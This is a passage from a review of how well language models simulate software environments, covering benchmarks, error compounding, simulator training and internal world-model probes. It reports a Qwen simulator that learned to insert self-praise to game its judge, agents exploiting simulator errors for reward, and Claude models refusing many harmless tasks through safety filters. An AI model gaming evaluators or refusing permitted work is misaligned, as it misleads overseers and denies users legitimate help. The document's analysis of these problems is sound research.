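The task is also much harder if the simulator does not receive the state and has to infer it from the history of earlier actions and responses, h = (a₁, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁). For example, it might have to work out that three lamps are left because ten arrived 40 commands ago and the shop has sold seven since. If the history fits several states, even a perfect simulator can only give each one a probability, P(s | h). When a prediction is wrong, the simulator may have inferred the wrong stock figure or misapplied a rule, and the response alone may not show which.

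### GPT-4 and the text games

*Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (Wang, Todd and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to measure how well a language model predicts an environment's response to an action. It used 31 text games about everyday tasks and simple science, such as boiling water. GPT-4 received the game's full state, the action and, in most versions of the test, a description of the rules, and had to predict the next state.

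When something changed, GPT-4 got the whole transition right at most 59.9% of the time. Without the rules, its best score was 54.1%. GPT-3.5 scored 26.8% under the conditions where GPT-4 did best, so the ability was already improving quickly between models.

The researchers also separated the direct effect of an action from what the environment does next. When a player turns on a tap, the direct effect is that the tap is on, and water then fills the cup in the sink. GPT-4 correctly predicted at most 77.1% of the direct changes and at most 49.7% of the changes that followed. When it had to predict both in one step, it often left out following changes that it could predict separately. It handled simple on-or-off properties well but made more mistakes with temperatures and camera settings, which required arithmetic or background knowledge.

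Four of the researchers tried the task on five games and averaged 80%, while GPT-4 scored 49% on the same transitions. But they had chosen the games on which GPT-4 did worst, and they knew the material well, so the typical gap between people and GPT-4 was probably smaller. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these numbers are mainly useful as a starting point.

### When the model has the state and the code

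*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) gave newer models even more help. For each of 400 actions in 167 environments, such as a fund manager's records or a phone login service, the model received the full state and the program code that carries out the action. It had to write the response and list every change to the state. The researchers applied these changes to the old state, compared the result with what the real code had produced, and counted the state as wrong if any value differed.

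The table shows how often each of the seven models predicted the whole next state correctly, grouped by how many changes the action made. The last column gives the overall score with reasoning on, and all other scores are without reasoning.

| Model | None | 1–2 | 3–6 | 7–12 | Overall | Overall, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 22% | 8.5% | 4% | 32.5% | 39.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 100% | 46% | 17% | 24% | 42.3% | 43.5% |
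| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 40% | 17.5% | 26% | 42.0% | 42.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 48% | 17.5% | 18% | 42.0% | 43.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 40% | 12% | 16% | 37.8% | 39.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 99% | 50% | 16% | 22% | 41.8% | 41.8% |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 44% | 14% | 28% | 41.0% | 41.3% |

A predictor that ignores the action and always answers "no change" would score 100% in the first column, so the near-perfect results there are less impressive than they look. It would also score 25% overall, since 100 of the 400 actions changed nothing. Even the best model scored less than 20 points above that.

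Reasoning made surprisingly little difference, even though chain of thought should help with tracing a program line by line. DeepSeek-V3.2 improved from 10% to 19% on actions that changed something, but no other model gained more than about 2.5 points.

#### Is it a cliff?

Liu and colleagues call the drop a "state-change cliff", because no model got more than 4% of the states right when there were exactly five changes. Some of the drop would be expected even if every change were equally hard, because a model has to get all of them right. If it gets each change right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets all k changes right with probability pᵏ. In the researchers' second test, which had 100 actions for each number of changes, GPT-5.4 scored 65% on single changes. The formula then predicts 42%, 27%, 18% and 12% for two to five changes, and GPT-5.4 did only slightly worse,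 with 37%, 23%, 13% and 6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell much faster, from 81% with one change to 5% with five, where the formula predicts 35%. For Gemini, at least, the larger updates must have contained harder changes.

The type of change also matters, and ten similar changes can be easier to predict than five different ones. One command blocked ten consecutive days in a rental calendar, which created ten almost identical entries, and six models predicted all of them correctly. Repetitive updates like this explain why several models did better with seven changes than with five or six. By contrast, checking a one-time passcode changed five different fields in three places, and no model predicted them all correctly.

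One of those five fields was the time of the check. Qwen3.5 identified all five fields, but its guess at the time was 34 seconds off, so its answer counted as wrong. This is the problem of ξ, because the code shows that the software will record the time, but the prompt does not contain that time. For the six models the researchers counted, clock values and automatically generated identifiers were part of the correct answer in 23–28% of the failures with three or more changes. They also affect smaller updates, such as an action with two changes that marked a task as completed and recorded the completion time.

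No simulator could have passed those tests, however well it understood the code, but they are a minority of the failures. Leaving them out would raise GPT-5.4's score on actions with three or more changes only from 19% to about 25%.

#### Errors with everything in view

Many of the remaining errors contradict information in the prompt. One command added three sightings to a database of wildlife observations, and the real software accepted them all. DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected them as duplicates made within a minute of each other, although their timestamps were more than 11 days apart. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 rejected them for supposedly invalid latitudes, including 38.75, which is valid. The code contained no rule for rejecting these sightings.

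DeepSeek also refused to mark a task as completed because it was "already completed", although the state in the prompt listed it as in progress. In another case, it was asked to analyse one Japanese share, Toyota, and added a full analysis of Sony. Business software often rejects duplicates and refuses to complete a task twice. The models seem to have relied on what such software usually does instead of following the particular code in the prompt.

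Training helps with some of this. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model with 4 billion weights on 6,230 examples, none from the environments in the test. The model got 45.3% of the states right, more than any of the seven much larger models, with or without reasoning. It may partly have learned conventions that these environments share, but its success shows that low scores on this test aren't necessarily due to a model being too small. The improvement came mostly from small updates, with the trained model scoring 80% on updates with one change and 2% on those with five.

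### When the model has only the history

*GLOBEBENCH* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) tested models without showing them the environment's state. In each of 1,632 tasks, the model saw the earlier actions and responses and had to predict the response to one more action. The tasks covered programming, business software, games, mathematics and science, and customer-service dialogue. A typical prompt, including the history, had about 27,000 tokens.

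GPT-6 Astra did best of the 20 models, getting 49.57% of the responses right. Grok 4.6 was next at 28.13%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 (26.35%) and Qwen 3.8 Max (25.31%). The weakest model, Laguna S2.1, got 2.45%. There were 631 tasks that no model solved and only four that all 20 solved. The newest models tested came out in September 2026, so later models may do better.

The researchers grouped the tasks by what the final action changed:

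| Effect of the final action | Tasks | Average of 20 models | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | 552 | 43.49% | 76.45% |
| Changes one item it names | 33 | 27.12% | 48.48% |
| Changes several items it names | 59 | 27.54% | 45.76% |
| Also changes items it does not name | 977 | 5.10% | 34.29% |

The last row doesn't show that models overlook indirect effects, such as the change to the lamp's stock when order 17 ships, because almost all of its tasks differ from the others in more important ways. The researchers generated 945 of the 977 tasks as long "audits", in which the final action asks for a detailed report on a history of hundreds of turns. They labelled all the audits as having indirect effects without measuring what the action changed.

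In 24 other tasks, an unnamed item changed, and the models averaged 51.88%, which is higher than their average when nothing changed. The programs that generated these 24 tasks also generated 47 tasks with no change. Among tasks from the same program, the models scored about 12 points higher when an unnamed item changed (95% interval 3 to 22). The comparison is small, but it gives no reason to think that indirect effects explain the low score in the last row.

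Average success was 42.3% when the deciding event was at most 40 turns back and 11.4% when it was further away. Distance may not explain this difference, which disappears among tasks from the same generating program. The longest audits have no short counterparts, so it is unclear how much of their difficulty comes from distance.

#### What the audits test

In one audit, every resource in a business system has a hidden number, and the first message gives formulas that use this number to determine which requests the system will approve. Over the next 720 turns, the system sets or changes the number for one resource 49 times without printing it. The response to the final action must include a decision on each of 24 requests, with the numbers behind each one.

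GPT-6 Astra worked out that the number had ended up at 89 and approved the first request. Grok 4.6 mistakenly arrived at 262, applied the formulas correctly to that number and rejected the request. Across 76 audits of this type, Astra had the right number for 84% of the requests and Grok for 4%. Astra passed 56 of the audits, GPT-5.5 passed three, Grok passed one and the other 17 models passed none. The weaker models had much more trouble keeping track of the state than applying the rules to it.

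All-or-nothing scoring makes the gap look larger than it is. In one audit of account balances, GPT-5.5's answer failed because one balance was off by 1, which also made the total wrong. The other 88 values were right. Grok and three other strong models got 74–93% of the balances right on audits of this kind. Astra passed all 51 audits, and Grok passed 29.

Some models also failed because they did not try for long. On 357 audits where Astra had a particularly large lead, GPT-6 Sol declined to answer 285 times, typically after about 1,300 tokens of reasoning. In one of these replies, it said it could not reliably compute the values from the history. Astra typically wrote about 28,700 tokens on the same audits. We don't know how many of these audits Sol could have solved with more work. Lack of effort doesn't explain Grok's failures, since it typically wrote almost five times as many tokens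 as Astra on the long audits as a whole.

#### Refusals and the grader

Four Claude models have low scores largely because they refused many of the tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 41%, and the older Claude Fable 5 refused 80%. Nearly all of these refusals came from Anthropic's safety filters against cyberattacks, which can also block harmless work on computer systems. Saban and colleagues count a refusal as a failure because a simulator that returns nothing is useless. This scoring is reasonable for someone choosing a simulator, but it makes the ranking a poor guide to what the models can predict.

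Opus 5.5 got 44.93% right on the tasks it answered. That number isn't comparable with Astra's, because the filters may have removed harder or easier tasks than average. The games give a better comparison, because Claude Fable 5.1 refused only 11 of 334. Counting those refusals as failures, Fable 5.1 got 50.6% of the games right and Astra got 53.0%. But Fable 5.1 scored only 21.63% over the whole benchmark, so the large gap between Astra and the other models comes partly from refusals and partly from the audits.

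The correct answers came from running the real action, which makes them more trustworthy than answers written by people or by another model. For the 76 audits with hidden numbers, the researchers also wrote the rules a second time, independently, and got the same answers. A program first checked each prediction for an exact match with the correct answer or a clear contradiction of it. It sent cases it could not settle, such as the outcome of a game move described in different words, to another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra.

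Terra is not very reliable on difficult cases. It agreed with the researchers' provisional verdicts on 79.2% of 130 borderline answers. It also comes from the same company as the leading model, although it could not see which model had written an answer. Neither problem is likely to have affected the audits much, because their answers are mostly lists of values that a program can compare.

### A response that looks right

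*EnvSimBench* scored the response and the state separately, and the two scores can differ widely. With five state changes, GLM-5 wrote exactly the right response 90% of the time but got the state right only 2% of the time. For GLM-5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, at least half of the wrong states with three or more changes came with a perfect response. In those cases, an agent using the simulator would have no sign that the state was wrong.

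Confirmation messages are short and follow a pattern, and the code usually contains their wording. "Order 17 shipped" would be the right response whether the shop had 3 lamps or 3,000. The number of lamps left depends on the particular shop, and the confirmation does not include it.

A model can also predict the state correctly and still get the response wrong. When an action failed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always predicted correctly that the state would stay the same, but only 15% of its predicted responses matched the real ones. It usually gave the right error message but left out the formatting that the software puts around it. Scoring only the response would have made Claude look far worse than DeepSeek, although Claude predicted the state better.

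A wrong response can look right to someone who doesn't remember the history. In one of the *GlobeBench* games, the player had reached the limit on crafting items 11 turns earlier, so trying to craft another returned an error. Qwen 3.8 Max predicted that it would succeed and wrote a natural-sounding confirmation. In another task, GPT-5.6 Sol returned a database record with the right products in the right format but gave the stock as 5 instead of 6. Of the wrong answers in which a model did respond, 53% contained at least one wrong value, and in 22% a wrong value was the only fault.

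AgentWorldBench scores this kind of answer very differently, using another language model, GPT-5.2, as the judge. The benchmark is part of *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), in which Alibaba's Qwen team trained models specifically to simulate environments. It has 2,170 responses from real environments, recorded while AI agents used terminals, websites, phones, search engines and other software. As in *GlobeBench*, the model has to predict each response from the history. GPT-5.2 compares the prediction with the real response and gives it 1 to 5 points for each of format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and overall quality. The benchmark converts the average to a score from 0 to 100.

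The team's larger model scored 58.71 and GPT-5.4 scored 58.25. These scores combine marks for factual accuracy with marks for other qualities, such as format and consistency, so they are not percentages of correct predictions. An answer that gets 1 out of 5 for factual accuracy and 5 for everything else still averages 4.2. All three models that the team used as judges gave the lowest marks for factual accuracy and the highest for format and consistency. The simulated responses therefore resembled the real ones more closely in form than in content.

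The rubric does handle unpredictable values better. The judge requires an exact match for anything that follows from the history, such as the contents of a file the agent has just written, but accepts any plausible value for a timestamp or process number. It would probably have accepted Qwen3.5's guess at the time of the passcode check.

A judge can also reward an answer for the wrong reasons. When the Qwen team used a similar rubric as the reward in training, the model learned to add self-praise to its simulated responses, such as saying that an operation had succeeded "with all fields correctly populated". This raised its score without making the simulation more accurate. The team reduced the problem by basing part of the reward on strict checks by a program.

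The smaller of the two Qwen simulators was tested on both benchmarks. On AgentWorldBench it scored 56.39, just above Claude Sonnet 4.6 and less than two points below GPT-5.4. On *GlobeBench* it got 14.46% of the responses right and came 15th of 20. It faced stronger models there, and the artificial audits are unlike the recordings of real software the simulator was trained to imitate. *GlobeBench* also gives no credit for a response with a single wrong number, which can still score well on AgentWorldBench.

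## Errors over many steps and what training changes

The benchmarks so far mostly test one response at a time, after a correct history. An agent that practises in a simulator needs dozens of responses in a row, and each one becomes part of the history for the next, so an early mistake can cause later ones.

Suppose a simulator gets each step right with probability p, its errors are independent, and nothing corrects them. The probability of getting n steps in a row right is then pⁿ. Over 40 steps, this is about 13% for p = 0.95 and about 67% for p = 0.99. For a 90% chance of getting all 40 steps right, p has to be about 0.997.

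Real environments rarely meet these conditions. Steps differ in difficulty, and if all of a simulator's errors concern refunds, an episode without refunds will have no errors, however long it is. Some errors also disappear before they do harm, as when a stocktake corrects the number of lamps in stock before anyone orders one. Other errors make further ones more likely, because the simulator has to continue from a history unlike those it was trained on.

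Mistakes are especially damaging in tracking repeated shuffles of a few objects, because each one stays in the result unless a later mistake cancels it. In *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (Lee, 2026), a small model read sequences of 43,687 shuffles while a separate program kept track of the order. In one run of 299 sequences, the model misread a single shuffle, the 278th in its sequence, and the recorded order was wrong at all 43,410 positions from there to the end. At 99.99% accuracy per shuffle, about 1.3% of sequences this long would be free of errors.

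### Tracking five shuffled objects

A forward pass has the same limited number of steps however long the input is. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) made this limit precise by proving that a circuit of fixed depth can compute whatever a transformer computes in one pass, if the circuit's gates can check whether enough of their inputs are on. Complexity theorists call the class of problems that such circuits can solve TC⁰.

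Some kinds of tracking are easily within this limit. To find out whether a light is on after many flips of a switch, a network can count the flips and check whether the total is even. It can count them all at once because their order doesn't matter, unlike the order of shuffles. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) explains that tracking five shuffled objects is among the hardest problems in NC¹, a class whose circuits may get deeper as the input gets longer. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) points out that any other problem in that class can be converted into this one. If TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, as most theorists believe, no transformer can track five shuffled objects in one pass for inputs of every length. The same applies to running program code and to following a chess game from a list of starting and target squares. With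 four objects or fewer, fixed-depth shortcuts exist.

The proof assumes that the precision of the numbers inside the network grows only with the logarithm of the input length, and that the model answers without first writing and rereading any working. Nobody has proved that the two classes differ. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* by Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), nobody has even ruled out that TC⁰ contains every problem a computer can solve in polynomial time. Such conjectures can turn out to be false. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each said that one of their AI models had disproved another conjecture, the exponential time hypothesis. Researchers were then organising an independent review, according to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*.

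The limit also concerns very long inputs. A computer can combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, so 1,000 shuffles take 10 rounds and a million take 20. A network with dozens of layers might have enough depth for any realistic document, if training led it to this method. The theorem therefore can't explain why models fail on short sequences. Without visible reasoning, Qwen3.8-27B gave the correct result of two shuffles in only 3 of Lee's 100 tests, and usually repeated the latest shuffle instead. It got 96 right when it wrote out its working.

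### What written working adds

Each token of working gives the model another forward pass, and the model can record the current order in the text for later passes to read. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) showed that working adds little if its length grows only with the logarithm of the input length, but that if it grows in proportion to the input, a transformer can imitate any machine that has a fixed list of states and a rule for moving between them. Tracking the order of five objects is a task of this kind, with 120 possible orders as the states.

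That proof uses an idealised form of attention and a slightly modified way of rescaling the network's activations. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves a related result, that a transformer with T steps of working can solve any problem that a circuit of size T can. Both papers prove that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them.

Current models write reasoning roughly in proportion to the length of the input. Lee gave ten models documents in which five people repeatedly swap rooms, and asked where everyone ended up. Claude Sonnet 5.5 typically wrote 3,092 tokens of reasoning for 100 swaps and 27,661 for 1,000, or about 30 tokens per swap in both cases. At 1,000 swaps, Sonnet, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol got all five documents right, while four other models got none right. One of the five documents ended with everyone back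 in their original rooms, so always answering "nobody moved" would have scored one out of five.

Writing out each step doesn't stop errors from compounding, because any step can be wrong. Qwen3.8-27B got every sequence of 8, 16 or 32 shuffles right. It also got every step right in 23 of 25 sequences of 64 shuffles, but in only one of four sequences of 256. If errors were independent and equally likely at each step, the result for 64 shuffles implies that about 72% of sequences of 256 would have no errors. Four sequences are too few to tell whether errors became more frequent as the text grew.

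### Leaving the state to a program

A language model can also write a program that simulates the environment, which an ordinary computer then runs. For the shop, the program would store the orders and the stock, and subtract the goods whenever an employee ships an order, the same way at step 400 as at step 1. If the model left out the rule that lists a product as sold out, every simulated sale of a last lamp would go wrong. But a developer could find the mistake by comparing the program with the real software, and would only have to correct it once.

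Programs work best for environments with a manageable number of rules. A few pages of code can keep track of a shop's stock, but they can't produce everything an angry customer might write or a search engine might return. To simulate the customer or the search engine, a program could store the facts while a language model writes the text.

The best comparison would have one model simulate an environment step by step and also write a program that simulates it, then check both against the real environment. Lee made only part of this comparison, because the model did not write the program. The model read the document in pieces and listed the swaps, and a ready-made program applied them in order. With this method, all seven models that Lee tested both ways at 1,000 swaps got all five documents right, including the four that had got none right by reasoning. Sonnet's typical time fell from 136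 seconds to 10, partly because it could read several pieces at once.

However, the documents were very easy to read. Each swap had the same wording, so a simple text-matching rule could replace the language model and still get every document right. Reading is much harder when people write freely. On 500 comments from issue trackers, where software teams discuss their tasks, a model that Lee had adapted for the purpose found the recorded value in 68.8% of cases, compared with 61.0% for a baseline that relied on how common each value was. A program can prevent mistakes in updating the state, but it will still apply a change that the model has misread.

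*EnvSimBench* is indirect evidence in favour of programs. The models it tested had the real code in the prompt and still got most state changes wrong, although a computer could have run that code exactly. But writing correct code for software without being given its rules is a different and probably harder task.

### Training a simulator

In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small open models on tens of thousands of recorded episodes from each of several text environments. They first tested single steps, then had seven AI agents carry out whole tasks inside the simulator and repeated the same actions in the real environment. The consistency ratio is the success rate of the repeated actions divided by the agents' success rate when working directly in the real environment. The table shows the results for the trained Qwen2.5-7B. The untrained models had three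 examples in their prompts.

| Environment | Best untrained model, one step | Trained model, one step | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 77.0% | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld (simple science) | 73.1% | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 49.1% | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 66.1% | 79.1% | 0.67 |

The formula pⁿ can be misleading, as it is for TextWorld. At 70.6% accuracy per step, only 3% of ten-step episodes would be free of errors, yet the agents' actions worked almost as often as they would have without the simulator. One reason is that the one-step test required exact wording, so a correct response worded differently counted as an error. An agent can also complete a task even if the simulator gets some detail wrong.

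In WebShop, most errors came from search results, which the simulator could not predict. When Li and colleagues started the simulation from real search results, the ratio for GPT-4o rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. Errors also depended on which agent was acting. A SciWorld simulator trained only on GPT-4o's episodes gave the weaker GPT-4o mini a ratio of 0.49. With the same amount of training data from four different agents, none of them GPT-4o mini, the ratio was 0.81. Weaker agents take actions that strong ones don't, and a simulator trained without examples of such actions predicts their results badly.

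Fine-tuning of this kind teaches a model to reproduce recorded text token by token. In *RLVR-World*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) added a round of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model only if its whole prediction was correct. They used a model with 1.5 billion weights and the same text games on which earlier researchers had tested GPT-4.

| Model | State unchanged | State changed | Overall |
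|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | 38.9% | 24.2% | 32.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 73.6% | 33.1% | 57.0% |
| GPT-4 | 73.9% | 51.6% | 64.8% |

The gain was 34.7 percentage points when the action changed nothing and 8.9 points when it changed something. The overall scores imply that about 59% of the test cases involved no change. A predictor that always answered "no change" would therefore score about 59%, assuming the game's score also stayed the same, and would beat the trained model. The 8.9-point gain is much better evidence that the model learned how the games work. A task-specific reward raised the overall score to 63.2%, but accuracy on changed states reached only 33.8%.

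*Qwen-AgentWorld* describes training on a much larger scale, in three stages. The first stage continued training existing Qwen models on more than 10 million recorded interactions, along with texts on subjects such as law and medicine. It gave little weight to responses that merely repeated the request, since these teach the model almost nothing about the environment. The second stage used 7,094 examples to teach the model to reason about the next response before writing it. The third was reinforcement learning, based mostly on the judge's marks.

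Training raised the smaller model's score on the team's own 100-point benchmark by 8.7 points and the larger model's by 4.0. When the team separately ran only the third stage, using only terminal sessions, scores on software engineering, web search and other tools also rose, by 5 to 12 points. The model may have learned something general about how software responds, but it may also have learned to produce what the judge scores highly, since the scores don't depend only on accuracy.

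### Agents that practise in a simulator

Agents can learn more when they train in a better simulator. The Qwen team had their larger model simulate 4,000 invented environments based on OpenClaw, a platform for AI agents that handle email, files and schedules. Training in these environments raised an agent's score from 47.9 to 55.0 on a separate benchmark of such tasks. When a general Qwen model simulated the environments instead, the agent scored 47.8, about the same as before training.

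Even the specialised simulator needed detailed information about the environment. On Tool Decathlon, a set of tasks across 32 applications, an agent's success rate went from 32.4% to 31.5% after practice in the simulator when the simulator had no special instructions. It reached 36.1% when the team told the simulator how to respond at each turn and what final state counted as completing the task. The team also added difficulties, such as temporary errors and incomplete results, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from a more accurate simulator and how much from harder practice.

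The simulated facts didn't have to be true to train an agent for web search. The team built 1,000 fictional worlds, such as a smartphone market in 2029, each around a database of a few hundred rows. Database queries supplied the correct answers, while the language model wrote the search results and web pages. An agent trained in these worlds scored 50.3% on a test of real web research, compared with 45.6% for an agent trained with a live search engine for the same number of steps.

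The simulator had instructions to leave important details out of its search results. The agent trained with it therefore learned to open full pages more often, from 2.5 to 4 times per task, a habit that happened to suit the test. The agent with the live search engine cut back to 1.5.

Learning to simulate can also help a model act. After the team trained a model only to predict responses, its success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks in a computer terminal, rose from 33.3% to 39.6%. In one task, the trained model correctly predicted that a mail server would reject an address before the server looked up where to send the message, and it fixed the right setting. The original model predicted the opposite and ran out of time. But the team compared the trained model only with the original, so other extra training might have helped as well.

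More accurate predictions don't always make an agent much more successful. In a test on web pages, Wu and colleagues raised their simulator's score for predicting changes from 49.9% to 65.1%. The success rate of an agent that used the simulator to choose its next click rose only from 12.1% to 14.3%.

### When errors become a strategy

To choose between two actions, an agent only needs a simulator to rank them correctly, so the simulator can get many other details wrong and still be useful. It is also safer to rely on when tasks are short and its state is regularly corrected with real observations.

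A simulator is less reliable when an agent can keep checking actions until one is approved. Li and colleagues let agents in WebShop use the simulator to check whether a purchase would succeed before making it. GPT-4-turbo's success rate rose from 17.7% to 33.3% with up to two checks, but was only 25.6% with up to 50. The researchers think repeated checking changed how the agent behaved. Repeated checking also gives the simulator more chances to approve a bad purchase. If it wrongly approves 5% of bad purchases and its errors are independent, the chance that it approves at least one is about 10% for two bad purchases and about 92% for 50.

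Training searches for rewarding actions on a much larger scale. Suppose the simulated shop never reduces its stock after a sale, and the agent earns a point for each order it ships. The agent will learn to ship the same three lamps again and again, which is useless in the real shop. Random errors are less dangerous, because an action that benefits from an error once may be hurt by a different error the next time. The agent is most likely to exploit an error that consistently raises its reward. The Qwen team's simulator had itself learned to exploit a similar weakness when it praised its own output to get a better rating from the judge.

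The Qwen agents were tested outside the simulator, so exploiting its errors can't explain their gains, although they may also have picked up some useless habits. Replaying an agent's actions in the real environment can reveal them. GPT-4o mini completed every TextWorld task in the trained Qwen simulator, but the same actions succeeded only 69% of the time in the real game. No one had trained it to exploit the simulator, so that gap came from the simulator's errors alone. If the gap widens while an agent is training, the agent is probably learning to use those errors.

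## What the network represents about the world it predicts

When a language model simulating a shop ships a lamp the shop does not have, it may never have tracked the stock, or it may have had the right number in its activations and failed to use it. The response is equally wrong in both cases, so researchers have to look inside the network to find out which happened. They look for an internal world model, a representation that tracks the state or rules of whatever the text is about.

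### Probes and edits

Researchers usually start by training a probe to predict some fact about the state from the activations. For a list of activations x, a linear probe computes

softmax(Wx),

where W is a table of numbers that the probe learns, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. The network itself does not change.

An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information in some form. But a powerful probe may compute the answer itself from a record of the input, so researchers need a control, such as the same probe on a network with random weights. The network may also contain information that it doesn't use. For example, the activations of the quantized models revealed their precision, but their answers did not.

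To test whether a network uses a representation, researchers edit the activations to represent a different state, then check whether the output changes to match. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) adds that an edit should change only its target. This helps distinguish a successful edit from damage to the network, which also changes its answers.

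### The Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A record of the game lists only the squares where players placed discs, so a reader has to work out the colours of the discs on the board.

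Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer network on 20 million such records of random legal games. The training data included neither the board nor the rules, but the network's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorised games cannot explain this, because a network trained without any of the games that began with one particular opening move still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

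Linear probes trained to classify each square as black, white or empty got at least 20% of the squares wrong, not much better than the 27% or so they got wrong on an untrained network. Probes with one extra layer got only 1.7% wrong, compared with about 26% on an untrained network.

Next, the researchers edited the activations until the probe classified one disc as the other colour, which changes the set of legal moves. After the edits, the network's predicted moves contained 0.12 errors on average, counting both illegal moves and missing ones, compared with 2.68 if the edits had had no effect. The edits worked just as well for boards that no legal game can reach, so the network cannot have learned the right moves for those boards from its training games.

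The linear probes had failed because of how the researchers labelled the discs. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg trained linear probes to predict whether a disc belonged to the current player or the opponent, instead of whether it was black or white, and accuracy rose from 75% to 99.6%. A probe may therefore fail only because its labels don't match how the network represents the same state.

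The network also seems to have more than one way of finding legal moves. In the second half of a game, it often computed them at an earlier layer than the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may be enough once few squares are empty. Even late in the game, editing the network's representation of the board changed the predicted moves, so the network was still using that representation.

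### A robot's path

*Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2023) looked for a state that changes while a program runs. The programs steer a simulated robot around a grid with commands such as "move" and "turn right". Jin and Rinard trained a network on 500,000 programs, each preceded by five examples of the grid before and after the program runs. Given new examples, the network wrote a correct program 92.4% of the time.

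The training text never included the robot's position partway through a program. A probe with one extra layer still had a combined accuracy of 79.1% when it used the network's activations to predict the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle. But the activations might have contained only the list of commands, and the probe might have learned to carry them out itself.

Jin and Rinard therefore gave the commands new meanings, worked out where the robot would have gone, and trained new probes on the same activations. A probe that was only carrying out a list of commands should have learned the new meanings equally well. Accuracy fell to 66.7% when all five commands changed meaning, and to 76.7% when left and right were swapped, a change that mostly mirrors the path. With a larger probe, the drops were only 6.2 and 1.7 percentage points. The activations fit the real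 meanings better than the invented ones, but some of the probes' success came from the probes themselves. Jin and Rinard did not edit the network's activations, so their experiment doesn't show that the network used the robot's position to write the program.

### An impossible map of Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each route was a line of text with a starting point, a destination and a series of directions, such as north or southwest. One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes in simulated traffic, and a third from random routes. All three gave legal directions for at least 96% of new trips, and the network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97%.

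A high rate of legal moves can be weak evidence of a world model. Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

They therefore tested longer sequences. If two histories h₁ and h₂ lead to the same state, then for every continuation c,

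c is possible after h₁ exactly when c is possible after h₂.

If a shop records only its stock, for example, receiving five lamps and selling two leaves it in the same state as receiving three, so the same orders can follow.

For Manhattan, the researchers took two routes that led to the same intersection and had the same destination. They had the network continue one route 30 times. The pair passed only if the network gave every direction in those continuations a probability of at least 1% after the other route. In another test, they made detours by sometimes replacing the network's choice with the legal direction to which it gave the lowest probability.

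| Training routes | Same-state test | Valid trips, no detours | Valid trips, detours at 10% of moves | Valid trips, detours at 75% of moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 10% | 99% | 6% | 0% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 5% | 96% | 4% | 0% |
| Random | 50% | 99% | 100% | 51% |

The same-state test is strict because a network must handle all 30 continuations correctly to pass. One that handled each correctly with probability 0.977, independently, would pass only half the time. When the continuations were one move long, the network trained on random routes passed every time.

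The researchers also drew the street map implied by 6,400 of that network's routes, adding a street wherever the network made an impossible move. Some streets left an intersection towards the northwest but led east, and others would have needed flyovers. The researchers drew another map from real routes with random errors added at the same rate, and it was much closer to the real street map.

### A good map, but the wrong place on it

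The impossible map came from the network's output. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found a much better map in the activations of the network trained on random routes. At 99.6% of intersections, they could read the taxi's position from the activations with at least 90% accuracy. The streets were somewhat less complete, with a probe finding the correct next intersection 89.2% of the time when given an intersection and a direction.

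To test whether the network used its representation of the taxi's position, researchers placed the taxi one move from its destination. They then edited the network's activations to represent another intersection, from which a different move would reach the destination. The network chose the right move for the new position in 93% of 200 tests, compared with 8% for edits using random intersections.

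The errors came mostly from the network representing the taxi at the wrong intersection. It represents more than 4,500 intersections in a space that mostly uses 244 dimensions, so the representations overlap, and activating one partly activates others. Normally the true position has the strongest signal, but that signal becomes much weaker when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 from its destination. Another intersection's signal can then become stronger, and the network may output a move that is legal there but not at the taxi's real position. Only 0.1% of positions in ordinary routes met both conditions, compared with 5.4% of those in the test used to draw the map.

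This also changes how to interpret the same-state test. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes, 94 of which failed. In every pair, the activations encoded the correct shared intersection for both routes, so the failures arose later, during the continuations. When they kept strengthening the signal for the true position, the same-state score rose from 0.52 to 0.69, and success with detours at 75% of moves rose from 63% to 72%. Many failures remained, so either the edit was imperfect or the network had other problems too.

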